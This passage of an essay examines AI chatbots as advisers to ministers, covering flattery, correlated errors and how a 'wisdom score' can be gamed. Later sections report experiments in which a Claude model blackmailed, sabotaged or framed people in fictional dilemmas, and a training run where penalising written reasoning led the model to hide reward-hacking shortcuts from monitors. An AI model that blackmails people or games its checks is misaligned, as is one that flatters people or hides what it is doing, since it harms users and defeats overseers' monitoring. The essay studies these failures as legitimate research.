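Even a good experiment with individual officials would miss some of what happens in a ministry, where advice usually passes through several people before it reaches the minister. Staff who know the subject can remove mistakes and flattery, which could make the effects weaker than those found in ordinary users. But staff also shorten advice, which can remove warnings. If three people in turn each keep a given warning four times in five, the minister sees it about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). Staff can also introduce flattery by telling the model whom the advice is for, as in AlgorithmWatch's test. We don't know which of these effects is larger.

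Ministers can now also consult a chatbot instead of their staff. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, suggests that a minister with a chatbot may question officials more sharply, or may become attached to superficial arguments and harder to advise. Politicians with few advisers have more to gain. The New Zealand Initiative's *Smart Support for Councillors* (2025) describes part-time councillors who receive hundreds of pages a few days before a vote and have no independent advice on them. Without a chatbot, they may have to trust whatever the council's own staff recommend.

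Another difference is that the minister is the only person in the conversation, while the decision affects a whole district. This probably makes flattery more harmful. In the quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied, flattering replies made people less willing to make amends to someone who wasn't there. In Maier's lottery experiment, the absent party was a charity, and ChatGPT was less generous to it when advising people than when the researchers asked it directly. Nobody has tested whether the same happens with officials, who at least have legal duties to people outside the conversation.

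Slow feedback probably makes over-reliance worse. Shaw and Nave's participants were much better at rejecting wrong advice when they received both payment and immediate feedback. A minister may have left office before anyone can judge a policy decision, so bad advice is unlikely to discredit the adviser.

Leaders can also choose advisers who agree with them. If five models each had an independent 50% chance of supporting closure, a minister who asked all five would find at least one supporter 97% of the time. Real models often agree with one another, so the true figure is lower, but the foreign policy benchmark shows that they can differ considerably on the use of force. Leaders have always picked agreeable people too, but switching to another chatbot is private and takes seconds, which makes it easier than dismissing a candid official.

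It is uncertain how many leaders would do this, since ordinary users didn't want more flattery than chatbots already gave them. Some evidence suggests that people follow advice selectively. Human-AI Coevolution's *Human AI interactions in public sector decision making* summarises a study in which participants overruled an algorithm when other evidence contradicted it, but were more willing to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. Following advice selectively is a different problem from trusting machines too much, and a warning about AI errors would not solve it.

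Finally, many offices may consult the same few models. AlgorithmWatch warns that what looks like agreement between officials may then be one chatbot's answer repeated. Suppose five offices estimate how many of the hospital's nurses will move, and each is typically wrong by 20. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the five is typically wrong by about 9. If all five use similar models and their errors correlate at 0.8, the average is still wrong by about 18:

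20 × √(0.8 + 0.2 / 5) ≈ 18.3

The minister would see five matching estimates and feel much more confident, with almost no gain in accuracy. Experiments on single users can't detect this, and nobody seems to have measured it in a government. The worry is plausible because the chatbots that took the pilot applicants' test mostly agreed more closely with one another than with the experts. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) considered a crisis over Taiwan and concluded that AI might either combat groupthink among advisers or make it worse. Offices could help by using different models, or by asking the same one for the strongest case against what they already believe.

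### Whose idea of balance?

Every test of wise advice needs a standard, and in politics people disagree about the standard itself. Two judges, or two elected governments, can disagree about whether a compromise over the rural hospital is balanced.

One answer is that the adviser should be a neutral analyst that sets out the options and who would gain or lose from each, without recommending any. Such an adviser could serve any government, as a permanent civil service is supposed to. It also keeps the developers' values out of the decision, or at least hides them. But a list of options is never entirely neutral, as the Cambridge researchers found when their merging rules determined which themes survived. A neutral analyst would also readily help a minister time the announcement of the closure to minimise protest.

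Another answer is that the adviser should argue for the public interest. The woman who will be in labour on a winter road isn't in the conversation, and somebody should speak for her. Human advisers often have such duties. Engineers, for example, are expected to object to an unsafe bridge whoever is paying them. But someone has to define the public interest for the model. In practice this would be an unelected private company, and its definition would reach every ministry that used the model, whereas a human adviser with strong views affects one office and has rivals.

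A limited version of this role is easier to defend. The adviser could insist on raising serious harm to people the minister hasn't mentioned and on pointing out existing legal duties, without insisting on a particular decision.

The remaining option is to leave value judgements to elected politicians, because voters can remove them. The public seems to want something like this. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports a survey in Britain and Japan in which people were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly opposed to handing decisions over to it. But ministers may not notice when they are making a value judgement. If they accept a recommendation to close the hospital "on safety grounds", for example, they also accept that safer surgery matters more than faster emergency care.

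An adviser can make that assumption visible. Suppose closure would prevent 12 serious surgical complications a year and cause three more emergency deaths (both figures are invented). On these two counts alone, closure is better only if the minister considers one death less bad than four complications. The adviser can do the division and explain that the recommendation depends on this judgment. It should leave the judgment to the minister, who has to defend it in public. This seems the best of the three approaches for most decisions, provided the adviser also raises harms the minister has overlooked.

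Someone still has to judge how well an AI adviser performs. A government that evaluates its own adviser may reward it for agreeing, and a developer has a product to sell. A panel with members from several parties would be more credible. Its members would rarely agree on a decision such as whether to close a hospital, but they can agree that a model's account of the evidence should stay the same when the minister's name changes, and they can test this without deciding which minister is right.

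## Would a wisdom score stay valid if models were trained to raise it?

A wisdom score would probably not stay valid for long if it depended mainly on what a model writes. A score can track wisdom well among models not trained to raise it, then stop tracking it once developers train for a high score, because training reinforces whatever raises the score most easily. There is good evidence that some training improves a model's behaviour well beyond the cases used in training, but that evidence is about misconduct, not advice.

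### Why a good measure can stop working

Economists call this problem Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A school inspector can learn something about teaching from exam results. If the government starts paying schools by their pass rate, some will drill pupils on old papers and others will stop entering weak pupils for the exam. The pass rate goes up, and the inspector learns less from it.

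Suppose a model's wisdom score is the sum of two unrelated parts, the substance of its advice and its wording. Among models not trained to raise the score, substance has a standard deviation of 1 and wording 0.5, so substance accounts for 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 80% of the variation in scores. Some companies then train hard for the score and others don't. This raises the standard deviation of wording to 2 but leaves substance unchanged, so substance now accounts for only 1 / (1 + 4) = 20% of the variation. Even with the same dilemmas and raters, a high score now mostly shows which companies trained for it.

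If every company trained its models equally hard to raise the score, the ranking of models would stay valid. But the scores would all be too high, so nobody could compare them with people's scores.

The Berlin test keeps its criteria secret. This works less well with a model in training than with people, because the model gets feedback on thousands of answers and can learn the criteria from that feedback alone.

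### Meeting the criteria in words

Each aspect of wise reasoning has a stock sentence that costs a model almost nothing to write:

| Aspect | Sentence that could earn the mark | Better evidence in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | "I can't be certain how staff will respond" | It identifies the one unknown that could reverse its advice |
| Change and context | "Circumstances may evolve" | It names an event that should halt the closure, such as ambulance posts still empty in November |
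| Other perspectives | "Residents may see this differently" | The plan contains something only residents would have asked for, such as an evening bus for visitors |
| Balance between interests | "A compromise could serve everyone" | It says who would pay for the compromise |

Raters who looked for the evidence in the last column would be harder to fool, but a developer could train a model to produce that evidence too. The model might learn to attach a halting condition to every plan, including plans where halting is useless. For example, once the surgeons have taken jobs elsewhere, the minister can't reopen the operating theatre by stopping the closure. So the test needs cases like this as well as cases where compromise is a mistake.

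### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

Developers usually reward a model's output, not the reasoning behind it. Johnson and colleagues point out that an answer may therefore please a human judge for the wrong reasons. They suggest that developers first train a model to recognise when a case calls for a particular strategy, such as humility, and only then train it to use that strategy. Alternatively, developers could have the model state both its strategy and its answer, and reward it only when both are right.

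The second idea makes lucky guesses rarer. A model that picks at random between closing and delaying has a 50% chance of giving the rewarded answer. If it must also pick the right one of four strategies, its chance falls to 12.5%. But the stated strategy is also text, and a model can learn which strategy to name with each answer without having used it. Somebody also has to decide which pairs of strategy and answer are right. Johnson and colleagues suggest using what a wise person would do, or whether the model's explanation is acceptable. The second option again relies on a judge who may approve for the wrong reasons.

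A clear advantage of training the choice of strategy first is that developers can test it separately. They could include many cases with strong evidence, where the right choice is to be firm, and see whether the model still chooses humility.

Johnson and colleagues also consider that training may never be enough, just as no amount of exposure to language will get a squirrel to talk. One reason is that a language model's computation has no feedback from later stages to earlier ones. They list some speculative changes to the design:

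- a checkpoint that pauses the answer when the model's confidence drops below a threshold
- labels that record how reliable each source of information has been
- a separate "auditor" that checks the answer for contradictions
- debates between independently trained models

The squirrel argument seems weaker for models that write out long reasoning and review it before answering. The proposed additions could also have the same weakness as the model they supervise. If developers train the auditor on human ratings, the auditor may approve the same phrases that please raters. A simpler option, which needs no new design, is for the health minister to ask the model "could you be wrong?" In research cited by Johnson and colleagues, that question led a model to bring up evidence of its own errors and biases.

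*Architectural Wisdom* proposes a separate layer that governs what the rest of the system may pursue. Before acting, the system would have to state how far ahead it counts consequences, for whom it counts them, and which losses nobody can reverse. In the hospital case, this should make it consider the loss of the surgical team, which the ministry could hardly reassemble. These are good questions, but no experiments have tested the proposal yet, and somebody would still have to build and train the part that decides whether the system has answered them properly.

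### Training advisers to be wise

Some writers on forums about AI safety want developers to make wise advisers a goal in itself. Leong, in *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, a prize-winning competition essay, compares four ways to do it:

| Approach | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Models learn to answer as particular wise people would | Those people may refuse, or may have left too little material |
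| Direct | Models learn from examples and human ratings of wise advice | Models may learn to please or mislead the raters |
| Principled | Researchers work out what wisdom is and build a model on those principles | The task is probably too big to finish |
| Scattergun | A model picks relevant sayings and anecdotes from a fixed list | Users get little help in applying them |

Leong thinks Goodhart's law is especially troublesome for the direct approach because people disagree about what is wise, it can take years and many situations to find out whether something was wise, and the wording of a question about wisdom is especially likely to reveal what the user already thinks. Leong prefers imitation because "this person would say that" is easier to check than "that is wise". Developers can ask the person whether they would say it or, if the person is dead, withhold some of their writings and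 test whether the model predicts them. A minister who consulted imitations of several advisers would also see them disagree, and might trust each of them less blindly.

This makes measurement easier, but the problem becomes choosing whom to imitate. In Glück's study, people the public nominated as wise scored only a little higher than everyone else. A model could also copy how a respected health economist writes about hospitals without asking the questions she would ask about the particular hospital at hand, and her withheld writings would test the model only on subjects she had written about. Leong describes the essay's assessments as "hot-takes".

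In *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, Leong argues that gains in wisdom could compound. A wiser system is better at telling good advice from bad and at noticing which assumptions need questioning, so it can more easily become wiser still. Leong has in mind organisations of people and AI systems working together, and expects reckless developers to be less interested in building them.

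Leong raises the objection that intelligence is much easier to train than wisdom because developers can use problems with known solutions. Leong replies that developers can also use such problems to train wisdom, but have to be more careful about how. This reply is incomplete, because wisdom can compound across versions of a model only if there is some way to tell whether each new version is wiser than the last. If the first version overvalues compromise and helps to choose the second, it will tend to prefer candidates with the same fault, so errors could compound as easily as gains. Neither errors nor gains have been shown to compound in this way.

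*Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’*, another entry in the competition, argues the opposite. It defines wisdom as the ability to form good views through intuitions that are easy to state but hard to justify. Its author would rather have AI systems that reason carefully in steps people can check, more like the philosopher Peter Singer than the Dalai Lama. Psychologists who study wise reasoning mean something more deliberate than intuition, so the disagreement is partly about what the word means. But the essay's practical point is a good one for advisers to governments, because a minister who is given an argument about nurses, rather than a hunch, can check it.

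In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber expects many groups to have an incentive to say that their AI is truthful, and thinks it might be too difficult to tell which AIs are. A high wisdom score would also be attractive to advertise, so there is reason to expect companies to train for it.

### Does training for character carry over?

The most useful experiments come from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It did so in 22% of cases on average. They then trained versions of it on different sets of example conversations, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words):

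| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemma, with the AI explaining its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with explanations | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

The first two rows show that examples of good behaviour helped much less than examples that also gave good reasons for it. The last row is more surprising because its examples look nothing like the test. In them, the user has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much material that resembled the test. The model trained on them also did best on a broader automated check of misconduct.

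The quality of the advice mattered a lot. As the last step in preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

Kutasov and colleagues also give an example of a test score that made a model look better behaved than it was. A later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas.

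This is encouraging for anyone who wants to train a wise adviser, since the most efficient examples were thoughtful advice. But the researchers measured the model's own misconduct, not whether users got better advice. Blackmail is also easy to recognise, while raters may disagree about whether a plan for a hospital is balanced. The researchers chose between many sets of examples using the test results, so some of the improvement on that test may come from this selection.

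A later assessment from the same company is more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended, often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement, not a controlled comparison, but it is seven months more recent and comes from someone who studies how these models work internally. Both accounts can be true if some training carries over and much of it doesn't. In that case, a model that has learned to give humble advice about hospitals may still be overconfident about a border dispute, so developers have to check whether the training carried over.

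Training directly for a score can sometimes produce improvements that extend beyond it, though. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that improved a model's results on several safety benchmarks at once, for ten kinds of failure including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in long test conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is likely because these failures already have fairly good benchmarks. Chen and colleagues distinguish them from tasks where flawed human judgement lets errors pass, and judging the wisdom of advice looks more like one of those tasks.

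### Penalising what the model writes

If answers can be hollow, a tester might read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and a developer might penalise bad reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a result on reward hacking that suggests this can backfire. Reward hacking means earning a reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task, for example by writing code that passes the checks without solving the problem.

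*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main numbers from a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less.

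If the 26% is a fair guide to how many shortcuts the model took, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Somebody who only counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the problem got worse. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The result came from one small run and concerned programming-style shortcuts more than advice, but flattery could plausibly behave the same way. Suppose a model writes in its reasoning, "The minister wants to close the hospital, so I'll lead with the surgical record." If developers penalise that sentence, the model may stop writing it and still lead with the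 surgical record.

Reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful even if nobody penalises that reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team therefore wants to inspect the model's internal activity directly, though training against those readings could presumably make them unreliable too.

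### Protecting the score

Hidden test cases are the simplest protection. They stop a model from memorising the dilemmas, but not from learning a style that raters like whatever the dilemma. They also become less effective if companies can test as often as they want. On a test with a reliability of 0.8, the random error in a score is typically about 0.45 standard deviations. A company that submits 50 equally wise versions of a model and reports the best result can expect a score about one standard deviation too high, which would put an average model ahead of roughly 84% of its rivals. Testers should limit the number of attempts and replace the cases regularly.

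It also helps to keep some measures out of training. Suppose a model's published score rises by two points after training, while its score on a measure the developers never used rises by half a point. If the two scores normally rise by the same amount, about three quarters of the published gain probably doesn't reflect greater wisdom. This check works only while developers don't use the second measure to guide training. If they keep adjusting the training until that score improves, they are training on that measure too, even if none of its cases appear in the training data. An outside body could hold the measure and tell developers only whether their model passed, although they would then learn less about what to fix.

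A score based on what users later decide is harder to game, because wise-sounding advice doesn't raise it unless it helps somebody. Testers could count the serious problems that trainee officials notice in new cases, but the trial would be expensive. If a good adviser raised the share of officials who notice a particular problem from 50% to 60%, a trial would need about 390 officials in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Developers could misuse this measure too. A model rewarded when officials' forecasts came true might steer them towards easy forecasts, such as that the hospital will still be standing in a year.

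Since every measure has some weakness, testers should combine several whose weaknesses differ. Suppose a polished but empty style has a 30% chance of scoring well on any one measure. If three measures fail independently, it will score well on all three only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If all three are LLM judges that reward similar styles, the figure could be close to 30%. A better set would include human ratings of advice on new dilemmas, a comparison of the advice before and after the minister's leaning is reversed, and a count of the problems officials notice later.

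Testers shouldn't simply average the results, because a model that flatters ministers could make up the lost points by writing beautifully about uncertainty. It would be safer to require a minimum score on each measure, as Baltes and Staudinger did with their five criteria. But a good model will sometimes fail one measure by bad luck, so if a model fails narrowly, testers should try it on new cases before rejecting it.
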